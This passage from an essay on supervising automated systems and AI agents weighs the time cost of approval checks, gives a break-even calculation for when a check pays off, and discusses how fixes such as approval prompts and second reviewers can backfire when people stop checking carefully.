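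Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual supervisors, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on whoever claims supervision works, as the NTSB wanted for Boeing's assumptions about pilots. However, democratic review would be slow, and is more practical for a city's welfare software than for every update to a car.

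### Whether the remedies cost too much

People buy machines to save time and labour, and most of these remedies use up some of that saving. *Regulating AI Agents* makes this point about agents, which appeal mainly because they work on their own. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and an agent one. If the agent has to stop four times and wait half an hour for each approval, it finishes in three hours, which still saves five. If it has to stop forty times, it takes 21 hours, and the person would have been quicker.

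A company can limit the cost by checking only what is worth checking. Suppose a careful check costs £5 and catches half of all harmful actions, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. The check pays for itself if a harmful action would cost more than

£5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = £10,000.

Deleting a customer database easily passes this test, while renaming a draft does not. The objection is therefore a good reason not to supervise everything, but it has little force against supervising the few actions that could do serious damage.

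### Whether the remedies make things worse

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) suggest that attempts to improve human performance may worsen the problem they address. They apply Bainbridge's idea of an irony to training, procedures and design as well as automation. They attribute the problem to designers planning for work as they imagine it, which always differs from the work people do. People adapt to fill the gap, and fixes that make their behaviour more uniform can take away their ability to adapt.

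In one reported case, anaesthetic teams received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart operations. The display suited the work so poorly that staff had to go through an elaborate set-up before every operation to get a usable screen, which they came to call the "normal" one. Procedures can cause similar trouble, and in unusual situations departing from them is sometimes safer than following them.

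Some remedies for supervision could fail because people stop checking carefully. If an employer requires a written reason for every approval, busy staff may paste in the same sentence each time. Adding a second reviewer may lead the first to check less carefully. Approval prompts are one such remedy, and Anthropic found that its users had stopped paying close attention to many of them.

Hollnagel and Dekker do not estimate how often fixes backfire, and they do not reject all fixes. They criticise Boeing, for instance, for insisting that pilots moving to the 737 MAX needed no extra training. They advise asking the people doing a job what gets in their way, including the stupidest thing they have to do to make the system work. Employers can combine such questions with trials. A hospital could have half its radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's, then compare how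 many errors each group makes and how long each takes, and check whether the first group starts typing "normal" just to open the software's report.
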